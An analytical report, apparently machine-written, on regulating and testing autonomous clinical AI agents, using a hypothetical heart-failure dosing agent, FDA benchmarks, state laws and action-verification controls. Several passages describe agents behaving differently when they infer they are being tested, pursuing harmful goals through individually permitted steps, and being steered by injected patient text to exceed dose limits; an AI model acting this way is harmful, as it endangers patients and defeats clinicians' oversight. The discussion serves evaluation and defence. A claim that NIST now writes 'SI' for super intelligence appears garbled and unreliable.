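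Agents authorised to handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision could add capacity where there are no clinicians to assist. If AI only makes existing clinicians faster, the number of clinicians still limits how many patients can get care, and Bergman warns that heavier patient loads may worsen burnout. This is a serious argument for autonomy, and a regulator who compares the agent only with an attentive doctor will miss it, because a rural patient's actual alternative may be a drive of several hours or a wait of several weeks.

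Bergman also objects to regulating the foundation model instead of the finished system. A 2026 White House executive order suggested that very powerful models affecting national security undergo voluntary federal review before release. He argues that such a review applies to the model, whereas clinical risk arises where somebody deploys it. This seems right, because the same model could power both a billing assistant and an insulin adviser.

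Device review and licensure are already converging. Lenz observes that the FDA has modelled its proposed "competency-based" evaluation on medical training, licensure, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. In its discussion paper, quoted by Digital Health Insights, the agency suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, which would resemble a probationary licence. Lenz doubts that it will, because the agency has offered this trade before and has been reluctant to make it.

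### How far the comparison with a clinician holds

A medical board can learn a good deal about a human candidate from an examination because it can assume years of training with patients and some awareness of one's own limits, but it cannot assume either of an agent. Goodman and Morgan argue that AI does very well on medical examinations and difficult diagnoses but is much worse at admitting uncertainty or asking for help when needed. An unattended agent needs that ability because a doctor may learn of a difficult case only if the agent escalates it. Goodman and Morgan compare the supervisor to a school principal who does not know about a problem until a student appears at the office.

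The proposal addresses this by following the examination with supervised practice. This works if the reviewers also look at cases that the agent did not escalate. If they see only the escalated cases, they will learn only how well the agent handles the uncertainty it detected.

Licensing also depends on the holder staying much the same between renewals. Renewal every year or two suits people, whose skills change slowly, but an agent can change suddenly when its supplier replaces the foundation model. An agent's licence would therefore have to specify the version that the reviewers examined, and a change of model would have to trigger at least a partial re-examination.

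Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, raised two further objections in *JAMA Health Forum* in September 2026. He wrote that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and that it can affect more people in one day than any licensed clinician can, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

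A supervised period long enough to license a trainee can be far too short for an agent, because the agent may see many more patients. Suppose reviewers check 500 supervised cases and find no harmful error. By a standard approximation, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is 3 divided by the number of cases, here 3/500 or 0.6%. A doctor with that error rate who sees 20 patients a day would make a harmful error about once every eight working days. An agent with the same rate that sees 10,000 patients a day would make about 60 harmful errors daily.

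Proponents can reply that an agent must treat many people to relieve a shortage. Both sides are right, and the conflict is mostly practical. A licensing office could cap the number of patients an agent treats at first and raise the cap as reviewed cases accumulate. The proposal to license an agent for one setting at a time is already a step in that direction.

The objection about profit is harder to answer. Doctors also earn money from their work, but they owe each patient a personal duty and can lose their careers if they harm patients through carelessness. An agent has no career to lose, and its developer has a reason to widen its use. Sharfstein proposes independent checks on promotional claims and close attention to the conditions of use. Bergman and Bressman share some of this concern. Bergman wants the institution that deploys an agent to carry real responsibility and to validate it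 on its own patients, and Bressman warns states against letting developers set the terms of a licence.

The licensing proposals seem right about procedure, since staged permission with an expiry date would improve on a single clearance. The word "licence" is less helpful because it suggests that a professional is responsible for the work, and no one is responsible for an agent's work unless liability law assigns that responsibility.

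Sharfstein's point about profit applies less well to a hospital that builds an agent for its own patients, because the hospital is not selling a product. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, so that regulators neither treat it as a commercial device nor leave it unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed support the plan. These centres are well placed to study a system on their own patients, which is where the Epic sepsis model often disappointed. The boundary would need care, because once a university hospital shares its agent with a dozen affiliated clinics, the agent becomes much like a product, and the clinics may lack the university's specialists to monitor it.

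### What California allowed and what its governor vetoed

Sharfstein emphasises the conditions in which an agent is used, and state law can regulate those conditions even if it leaves the software to the FDA. One of his examples is an agent that adjusts blood-pressure medication. Patients may trust it when their own doctor recommends it, but it may carry more risk when anyone can use it without a doctor.

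California's SB 903 would have written such a condition into law for mental health care. In a press release from Senator Padilla's office, the bill's author said AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". An AI system would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval to make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or triage and screen patients. It could have held therapeutic conversations on its own only if the FDA had authorised it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. It could have scored a standard questionnaire, but not decided what the score meant for the patient.

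Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 on 30 September 2026. The bill had passed its final votes by 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom thought the restrictions too broad, including the need for direct approval of routine screening decisions, and invited further work. TechNet, a technology industry group, had warned of "a clinician bottleneck" in a field short of clinicians. The complaint has some force for routine screening, where a professional would have had to approve thousands of unremarkable results, but much less for treatment plans.

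Newsom signed AB 1979 on the same day. It is shorter and in some ways more sweeping, because it covers clinical care in general. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the board as neutral. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), forbids health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in such a function. The second rule closes a loophole in which an agent decides on an insulin dose and a medical assistant merely enters it.

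The law exempts reminders and other communication that involves no professional judgement, so a California clinic can let an agent remind patients to take their tablets. Letting an unattended agent change a patient's insulin looks unlawful, and letting one renew a prescription probably is too, because prescribing requires a licence. If AB 1979 follows California's usual timetable, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Violations by doctors go to the state's medical boards, and a licensing board can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice.

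AB 1979 does not define "independently". If a doctor approves 200 agent-drafted renewals in ten minutes, the agent has arguably not acted independently, but the doctor may have exercised very little judgement. The law requires clinics to take reasonable steps to preserve a professional's ability to exercise independent judgement, but it states this duty for "clinical decision support", which it defines as AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output to aid a decision. That definition describes a static model, and only the ban on independent performance clearly applies to software that acts.

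These two rules also apply to health facilities and medical offices, not to companies that offer an agent directly to the public. AB 1979 extends California's medical confidentiality law to businesses behind consumer health chatbots. An earlier law, AB 489, has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed professionals since January 2026 (Hooper Lundy, *California's AB 489 Signed into Law, Targeting AI Misrepresentation*). A company that avoids professional titles could comply with AB 489 while offering medical advice, although laws against unlicensed practice would still apply.

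Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding clinical decision support. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards. California clinicians therefore have a stronger legal claim to their own judgement, but without the bill's specific protection against retaliation when they override a system their employer has bought.

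### Sandboxes and bills to let AI prescribe

Other states have looked for ways to let agents do more. In a regulatory sandbox, an agency temporarily relaxes a particular rule for a company, and the company accepts conditions and supplies data. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot runs under such an agreement. A sandbox suits a new technology because the permission is narrow and expires automatically, but the agency and the company negotiate its terms case by case. Bressman accepts sandboxes as a response to slow federal action and urges states to align their standards, so that an agent does not face a different test in each state.

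A state can waive its own rules on who may prescribe, but not federal device law, which still binds the manufacturer if the agent is a medical device. Britain avoids this split in authority because its medicines and devices regulator runs its own sandbox for AI devices, the AI Airlock, which Freyer and colleagues describe as being in its second phase.

Penn LDI counts more than 250 state bills that affect AI and at least one bill in Congress to license AI to prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state concerned had authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the product. Requiring both permissions is sounder than asking either regulator to do the other's job, but it would work only if the FDA first decided how to review such a system.

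### The European Union

EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. Software that helps clinicians to diagnose or treat has a medical purpose, so it counts as a medical device. Freyer and colleagues explain that such systems in intensive care would usually fall into class IIa or higher, so they would need certification by a notified body and would therefore also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Software that the FDA exempts may thus need a certificate before an EU hospital can use it. Despite this stricter law, European certifiers had approved one device based on a language model by May 2025, and British certifiers had approved another.

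The AI Act places these main duties on high-risk systems:

- **Risk management.** The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, not only before release.
- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events, so that others can trace how it operated.
- **Human oversight.** The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.
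- **Deployer duties.** A hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer.

The last group adds most to device law, which deals mainly with manufacturers. For the other groups, the Act is meant to avoid a second procedure. The notified body checks the AI requirements during the device assessment, and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents for both laws.

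As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but that date has changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products, and lawmakers took up the timetable in 2026. Many guides still give the original date, so a developer should confirm the date in the amended text. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. Device law already applies to clinical agents, regardless of the Act's timetable.

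Much of the Act is written for systems that return an output to a person. Its oversight rules require that someone be able to disregard or reverse that output, which is straightforward for a risk score. Once an agent has sent an order to a pharmacy, however, reversing it means sending a cancellation, which may not arrive before the patient collects the drug. The duty to keep logs suits agents better, although the Act does not expressly require a record of every tool call.

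The Act's rules on change are also awkward for an agent built on another company's model. The Act's counterpart to the PCCP covers systems that continue to learn, and Freyer and colleagues explain that an unforeseen substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the supplier replaces the foundation model, the change does not come from the agent's own learning, and the developer may not have foreseen it. The developer would then have to decide whether the change is substantial, possibly after patients have begun to use the altered system.

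## Testing an agent before it is deployed

Somebody has to show that the agent works, whichever body grants permission. The manufacturer of a static model can run it on records with known outcomes and count the errors. This method does not suit an agent that holds open-ended conversations. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's concern that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for a representative sample to be practical.

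The competency-based approach in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper therefore relies on sampling, as medical training does. Examiners sample a doctor's knowledge and judgement rather than testing every case the doctor might meet, then watch the doctor work. The FDA's version consists of benchmarking, which involves no patient care, and clinical confirmation, which checks the product under real or realistic conditions.

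A hypothetical agent that adjusts heart-failure drugs illustrates the programme. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Doctors usually start several drugs at low doses and raise them over weeks or months, checking blood pressure, pulse, potassium and kidney function. Each week the agent asks the patient about symptoms and reads home measurements and recent blood results. It then changes a dose, keeps the doses the same, or refers the case to a nurse or doctor. One drug, spironolactone, can raise potassium enough to stop the heart, so the agent falls near the riskiest corner of the FDA's grid and would need most of the programme.

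### The whole product, as configured

The FDA would evaluate the finished device, so the tests also have to cover the parts outside the foundation model. The law firm WSGR lists the workflow and the user interface among the factors that can change a device's performance. A foundation model may be able to identify exactly when potassium is too high for spironolactone, but that doesn't help if the harness passes it only the five latest blood results and potassium is not among them.

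For the same reason, a general model's examination score is weak evidence of how a product built on it will perform. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) cites the 2023 headlines about an early version of ChatGPT passing the US medical licensing examination. That version could not search patient records or send orders to a pharmacy. The developer of the heart-failure agent should therefore fix the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and dose limits before testing starts, and report the results as applying to that configuration.

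Design also affects how much there is to test. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, as using a language model to conduct the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medical logic. This appears to conflict with MedTech Dive's report that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, unless the report excludes products whose medical logic is fixed.

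A fixed protocol would make the heart-failure agent much easier to test. Suppose its dosing rules depend on potassium, kidney function, blood pressure and current dose, and the developer divides each into ten bands. That gives 10,000 combinations, and a computer can check them all in seconds. The developer would still have to test whether the protocol receives the right facts from the conversation.

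### The ten benchmark elements

A benchmark is a reusable set of test cases with a defined scoring method. The FDA proposes nine elements for generative devices, in three groups (safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability), and a tenth for agents. Developers would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. The elements in the table follow Innolitics' account, and the tests are illustrations.

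| Group | Element | A test for the heart-failure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Over four messages, mild tiredness becomes breathlessness at rest. |
| Safety | Staying within scope | The patient begs for sleeping pills, or pastes in text telling the agent to ignore its dose limits. |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | Two guidelines disagree about a patient with poor kidneys. |
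| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | A switch from lisinopril to sacubitril-valsartan needs a 36-hour gap, because the overlap can make the throat swell. |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | The patient uses a salt substitute that contains potassium, but mentions it only if asked. |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | The patient's scale reports pounds and the clinic's rule uses kilograms. |
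| Clinical proficiency | Communication | A patient who reads poorly must understand which tablet to halve. |
| Generalizability | Reliability | The agent meets the same case ten times, in different words. |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Patients differ in age, dialect and literacy. |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | The laboratory system returns an empty result. |

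Escalating every tired patient counts as a failure, and so does refusing to discuss the drugs the agent manages. Without these penalties, a developer could get an excellent safety score with an agent too cautious to be useful.

Repeated runs matter because the same prompt can produce different answers. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time will usually pass a single run, but if the runs are independent, its chance of passing ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

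The great advantage of a benchmark is that the developer can include as many dangerous cases as it likes. If one dosing decision in 2,000 involves a potassium emergency, a random sample of 500 real decisions has a 22% chance of containing at least one. The developer can instead write 200 such cases, or have software play the patients. WSGR reports that the FDA is open to synthetic data and virtual patients but asks how developers should account for differences from real data and patients. The differences may be large. Software that plays a patient tends to answer the question, whereas a real patient may reply two days later about something else.

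Publishing a benchmark lets regulators compare products, but it also weakens the test. The cases may end up in a foundation model's training data, which can expose the model to the answers. Scores can also bunch near the maximum and no longer distinguish good products from mediocre ones. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret. This would help with leaked answers, but somebody would have to pay for new cases. Recent models also often infer that they are probably being tested, so good behaviour on a benchmark is weaker evidence of how they will behave with patients.

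### Testing how the agent acts

The agent-specific tests, which don't apply to a static model, check whether the agent plans within safety limits, recognises tool errors, and stops for a person before an irreversible step. The developer needs a simulated clinic for these tests, with working copies of the patient record, laboratory system and pharmacy, so that the agent's mistakes don't hurt anyone.

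To test planning, the developer can give the agent a goal that conflicts with a limit, such as reaching the target doses by the end of the month when the clinic allows only one dose change every two weeks and a potassium result is still outstanding. A sound plan respects these constraints and misses the deadline. The scorer has to read the sequence of tool calls as well as the final doses, because an agent can reach the right doses by raising two drugs on the same day, and if the patient then faints, nobody will know which drug to reduce.

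An agent can easily notice a tool's error message, but it is more likely to miss that a normal potassium result is six months old or belongs to another patient with the same surname. The developer should plant both obvious and subtle faults, and check that the agent never treats a missing result as a normal one. The developer should also make the simulated pharmacy accept an order and then fail to confirm it, to see whether the agent looks for the existing order before sending another.

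Specifying when an agent must stop for human approval can be difficult, because the developer must first decide which steps cannot be undone. A clinic can still cancel a queued pharmacy order, but a patient who already has the tablets at home may act within hours on a message to take two tonight. The agent therefore has to stop before sending the message as well as before placing the order. The test should also leave the request for approval unanswered for a day to see whether the agent waits. The scorer should check the doctor's simulated inbox for the request rather than rely on the agent's statement that it asked.

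### Five ways to confirm the results clinically

Benchmarks may miss problems that arise with real users, workflows and patients. The FDA therefore lists five methods of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. It says not every device would need the last, a prospective study.

**Retrospective evaluation** runs the agent on the records of past patients. For the heart-failure agent, it would expose problems with real data, such as duplicate drug lists and blood pressures typed into the wrong field. It can test individual decisions but not a whole course of treatment. If the agent would have raised a dose in March and the doctor did not, the April potassium result in the record reflects the doctor's choice. The record also lacks answers to any questions the agent would have asked but the doctor did not.

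**Shadow deployment** runs the agent in a live clinical workflow without affecting care, as Arnold & Porter describe it. Clinicians treat patients as usual and never see the agent's outputs. The clinic learns whether blood results arrive in time, how often the agent would escalate, and where it disagrees with the staff. A static model can run this way unchanged, but an agent has to be set up so that its orders go to a dummy pharmacy and its questions go to no one. The clinic is still limited in judging the agent's course of treatment, because each patient's next result follows from the clinician's decision rather than the agent's.

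**Standardised patient interactions** have the agent talk with trained actors, as medical schools do with students. An actor might say he feels fine and reveal only under questioning that he now sleeps in an armchair because he cannot breathe lying down. This tests the agent's conversation with patients, which shadow deployment leaves out. However, actors are expensive, and their lab values, such as potassium, do not change in response to the agent's decisions.

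In **clinician adjudication**, clinicians judge the agent's decisions in real cases. If they see the agent's plan and a doctor's plan without knowing which is which, their opinion of AI affects the verdict less. They can judge whether a dose change was reasonable, but they will also miss the salt substitute if the record omits it.

**A prospective study** follows patients from the start under a plan fixed in advance, and sometimes assigns them at random to the agent or to usual care. If the agent's decisions take effect during the study, it can show whether patients do better, and it records which messages they misunderstand and which advice they ignore. It is also the most expensive method. If 1% of patients under usual care develop dangerous potassium levels, a randomised trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% at the usual 5% significance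 level. A smaller trial could show that the agent gets patients to their target doses sooner without detecting a doubling of the most serious harm.

The methods test different things, so a developer should not assume that a later one replaces the earlier ones. A trial of 2,300 patients per group may never include a rare drug interaction that a benchmark tests 50 times. For the heart-failure agent, a reasonable sequence would be benchmarks, old records, actors, some months in shadow mode with clinicians judging the disagreements, and then a trial in which a nurse approves every change. That trial would measure how the nurse and the agent perform together, but not how the agent performs once the clinic removes the nurse. According to DHInsights, the FDA accepts that the performance of the human-AI team may be the right measure for some uses.

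### Grading when several answers are acceptable

A patient on four heart drugs has a blood pressure of 98/60, a potassium level at the top of the normal range, and no symptoms. One cardiologist would raise the beta-blocker dose, a second would wait two weeks, and a third would repeat the blood test. All three choices are defensible, but raising the spironolactone dose or ignoring the potassium result would not be.

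Graders can handle such cases with a rubric that lists what an answer must, may and must not contain. The FDA's principles, as Innolitics summarises them, call for rubrics based on guidelines or validated by experts. Under these principles, developers would set the methods and pass marks before testing, and the people who judge the answers would be independent of the product's manufacturer and the foundation model's developer.

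The pass mark also depends on what the agent is compared with. The FDA suggests two comparators, a qualified panel and a median clinician, and the median clinician would usually be easier to match. An agent could match the median clinician's average score and still make errors that no clinician would make, such as dosing from another patient's results, so the rubric should list some errors that fail the product regardless of its score. According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be the care a patient would otherwise get, including delayed specialist review or no treatment. This is a fair question in heart failure, where many patients remain on starting doses because nobody has time to adjust them.

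Clinicians cannot read tens of thousands of test conversations, so developers want language models to grade them. The FDA's paper allows this if the grading model meets the same expectations of independence as a human expert. Innolitics, which has campaigned for such graders since 2024, adds that developers should validate the grader on a sample that people have also judged. Independence matters because an agent and a grader that run on the same foundation model may both misread a guideline in the same way, in which case the grader will mark the error as correct.

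Overall agreement with clinicians is a poor test of a grader. If 2% of the agent's answers are dangerous, a grader that passes every answer agrees with the clinicians 98% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. The developer should separately report the share of dangerous answers the grader catches, measured on a sample that contains many of them. A language model could sensibly grade routine cases, with a person grading any answer that bears on a life-threatening decision.

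### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 indicates how much a strong benchmark result can establish. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reaches a diagnosis by deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that runs a simulated panel of clinical experts working together on each case.

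*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a test of Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of them. Generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Microsoft also reports that diagnosis with the system cost an estimated third to half as much as with existing systems, because it avoided unnecessary tests.

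These differences are large and can't reasonably be explained away entirely, but their size depends a good deal on the conditions. MAI-DxO was 3.7 times as accurate as doctors without references, 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them, and 1.7 times as accurate as doctors on the emergency cases. The earlier version of the benchmark did not let doctors look things up, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* notes, and its doctors also worked without colleagues.

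박 also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors in the comparison were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. This objection is strong if the system is meant for a teaching hospital, but weaker for a rural clinic, where a generalist may be the only doctor available.

The more serious limitation is that the simulation treated no patients and so, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, did not establish patient outcomes. A published case already contains the facts that somebody thought worth recording, and it ends with a known diagnosis. An emergency department also sees many people with nothing seriously wrong, and a system that excels at rare diseases might over-investigate them. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess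 Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned.

In the FDA's terms, MAI-DxO has done very well at benchmarking, but most of its clinical confirmation remains to be done. Epic's sepsis model is a reason to wait for the hospital results, because it lost much of its reported accuracy at Michigan even though it produces only one output. The heart-failure agent needs more testing than either, because it changes treatment repeatedly and each decision affects the patient's condition the following week.

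### Disagreement over "competency"

Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA's paper was a step in the right direction and an "open acknowledgement that this is a totally different beast". Lenz considers the five confirmation methods reasonable and notes that they have precedents with other kinds of device.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability that no test has established. It would rather test named tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate, and report where a system is reliable, where it is not and what remains uncertain. Most of the ten elements already describe abilities of this kind, so the two positions are closer than they appear. But the Chamber is right that a single overall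 grade is dangerous. A developer ought to set a separate pass mark for each element, so that excellent communication cannot compensate for wrong doses.

The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence. It could plausibly be enough when a system's outputs do not affect its later inputs, as when software drafts a summary for a doctor to check. The heart-failure agent needs more evidence than shadow deployment can provide, because its decisions affect every later blood result.

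Lenz makes a more basic objection, that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets users' needs). New names may only confuse people. More importantly, the FDA does not explain how a developer should write the specification for a product whose outputs vary, and without one the developer has no basis for setting a pass mark. For the heart-failure agent, "never raise spironolactone when potassium is above 5.5" is easy to write down and test. "Escalate when the patient seems worse" is at least as important but harder to test, because two good nurses might apply it differently.

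The FDA also asks for advice on how large these studies should be, conceding that some may be too small to measure traditional outcomes. Sample size will determine much of the cost, and a small company could probably afford a few hundred adjudicated cases but not a trial with thousands of patients.

Provider groups are more concerned with who does the testing. They want developers to be responsible for these devices partly because, as Vaidya reports, they consider developers best equipped to evaluate them. Developers know their own products best, and a small clinic cannot build a simulated pharmacy. But developers also have the most to gain if their product passes, which is why the FDA's principles call for independent judges. A developer also cannot run the shadow deployment alone, because it needs the hospital's own patients, laboratory feeds and staff.

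## Limiting and recording each action

An organisation needs controls that work during each real case, even if an agent performs well in tests. A static model needs few such controls, but the heart-failure agent can change doses and message patients, so a mistake or a malicious instruction can directly affect a patient.

An organisation would build five controls, roughly in this order: an inventory of its agents, an identity for each one, narrow permissions, a check on each risky action, and a record of what happened. The inventory comes first because a hospital cannot restrict an agent it does not know it has. Human approval and, for machines, physical interlocks supplement these controls.

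### An inventory with named owners

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) describes "agent sprawl", in which departments adopt agents separately and the hospital ends up with duplicate agents, unclear responsibility, and permissions that outlast their purpose. For example, a nurse might run a six-month pilot and then change jobs, leaving an orphan (an agent without an active owner) that still has access to the pharmacy system.

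The remedy is one register that lists every agent, its tasks, its permissions and the person or department accountable for it. Prakash and colleagues also want each agent to have an expiry date, after which the hospital's systems automatically revoke its credentials. This may be the most useful entry, because it keeps forgotten agents from running indefinitely. But when the heart-failure agent expires, some patients will be halfway through a dose increase, so the register should warn the agent's owner in time to hand those patients over.

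### Identity and permissions

Letting an agent use a doctor's account to connect to a patient-record system is a mistake, even though it is the easiest method. The agent can then see and order everything the doctor can, and the record shows the doctor's name on each of the agent's actions.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends giving each agent a separate identity that other software can verify cryptographically. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an organisation should tie that identity to an accountable user, department or supervising agent, and manage all agent identities centrally. The organisation should also record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user.

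IMDA's advice on permissions starts from least privilege, the principle that an agent should get only the tools and data its task requires. The heart-failure agent needs home measurements, blood results and drug lists for enrolled patients, but not psychiatric notes or the ability to order opioids. IMDA adds that permissions should normally expire after a set time or session, and that an agent should not be able to pass them on. It also says users should not give an agent more access than they have themselves, so a receptionist could not get a dose changed by asking the agent.

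IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in the prompt, mainly because access controls are more reliable, especially against prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a patient's message might lead the model to try to order sleeping pills, but the pharmacy system would reject the order if the agent had no permission to place it.

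Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA acknowledges that most current permission systems have fixed scopes and are designed for one person per account, so they work poorly for an agent that serves several users or creates further agents.

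The framework's case studies describe what companies do, but they are weak evidence that the controls work. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and does not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rate. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents that come with purchased software to the supplier's own platform. The same default would help a hospital that buys software without realising it includes an agent.

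The United States is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to link an agent's identity to the person who authorised its action. They list existing standards that might help, such as OAuth, which lets a program act on someone's behalf with limited permission, but they set no requirements.

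The NIST project's paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November 2026 talk, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper wrote "AI"). The proposed examples are office work, security and software development. Public-facing agents may not be covered until a later phase. A hospital whose agent talks to patients can use the technical standards, but there is no NIST guide for its situation yet.

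The question about unpredictable actions is the hardest. Least privilege suits an agent that adjusts four named drugs, but an agent that manages "whatever the patient needs" would either constantly be refused permission to act or have permissions so broad that they would hardly limit it.

### Checking the action before it happens

Permissions determine what kinds of action an agent may take, but not whether a particular action is justified. The heart-failure agent may be allowed to raise a patient's spironolactone, and may request a sensible dose, even though nobody did the potassium test it relies on. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) points out that software that inspects only the request cannot detect this, because whether the test was done is recorded in another system.

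Salfeld-Nebgen's solution is to take away the agent's power to carry out designated high-risk actions. The agent can still plan as it likes, but it has to collect evidence and submit it to a separate program, the hub:

1. The agent tells the hub what it wants to do. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence required.
2. The agent asks independent sources for attestations, which are digitally signed statements that a condition holds. Each one contains the request's identifier and an expiry time.
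3. The agent submits the attestations. The hub checks that they are all present, genuine, current and meant for this request, and then applies fixed rules to the facts in them.
4. If the rules allow the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. It logs the decision.

Each source signs with a secret key that the agent does not have, so the agent can deliver an attestation but cannot forge or alter it. The identifier prevents the agent from using evidence from one request to support another.

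In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, prescribing a controlled drug requires attestations from the patient record, a drug-interaction service and a source that verifies the prescriber's registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The table adapts the method to a hypothetical increase in spironolactone from 25 to 50 mg a day.

| Source | What it attests | If the attestation is missing |
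|---|---|---|
| Patient record | The patient is enrolled and currently takes 25 mg | The hub refuses, and staff check the drug list |
| Laboratory system | Potassium and kidney function were within limits in the past week | The hub refuses, and the agent arranges a blood test |
| Drug-interaction service | The new dose is safe with the patient's other drugs | The hub refuses, and a pharmacist reviews the case |
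| Licensing register | The responsible doctor has a valid licence | The hub refuses, and the clinic finds another doctor |
| The hub's earlier receipt | The agent has booked a potassium test for the week after the change | The hub refuses until the agent books the test |

The last row uses another of Salfeld-Nebgen's ideas. Each completed action produces a signed receipt, and the rules for a later action can require that receipt.

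If any attestation is missing, expired or belongs to another request, the change is blocked, even if the other four are valid. This protects the patient from a bad order, but the patient still needs treatment, so the clinic has to decide what to do next.

Blocking a change can also harm patients. If each of the five sources has a 99% chance of responding in time, and their failures are independent, all five will respond in time about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). The hub would then block about one in 20 sound changes because a source didn't respond in time. A day's delay rarely matters when raising spironolactone, but it could be dangerous when a patient with high potassium needs to stop taking it. The clinic should therefore require less evidence to stop the drug than to increase it.

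The hub can only enforce the rules people give it, and those rules are easy to get wrong. Salfeld-Nebgen's sample rule requires a valid DEA registration for every prescription, although American law requires one only for controlled drugs. It also excludes every patient under 18 and does not check the dose, so a tenfold overdose could pass unless the interaction service caught it. The rule is an illustration, not a clinical protocol, but a hospital could easily make similar omissions. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the method cannot guarantee a rule is correct.

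True attestations can also support a bad plan. Suppose all five statements are accurate, but the patient told the agent yesterday that she nearly fainted on the stairs. No source in the table attests to symptoms, so the hub would allow the increase. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of individually permitted steps. The sources can also be wrong. A valid signature confirms that the result came from the laboratory, but the blood may have come from the wrong patient.

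Salfeld-Nebgen is only partly right to argue that institutions have long governed doctors by demanding evidence when they act, not by monitoring how they think. Medical schools, licensing boards and case reviews all examine a doctor's reasoning. The action check resembles a pharmacist's check on a prescription, which is valuable because it is independent but was never meant to make up for a poor doctor. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a prototype but has not yet measured how many harmful actions it would stop.

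### UpDoc's rules and what the FDA cleared

UpDoc, a California company, also keeps the final decision outside the language model, but it relies on clinicians' rules. Its FDA-cleared insulin product is designed differently from the heart-failure system it has yet to build.

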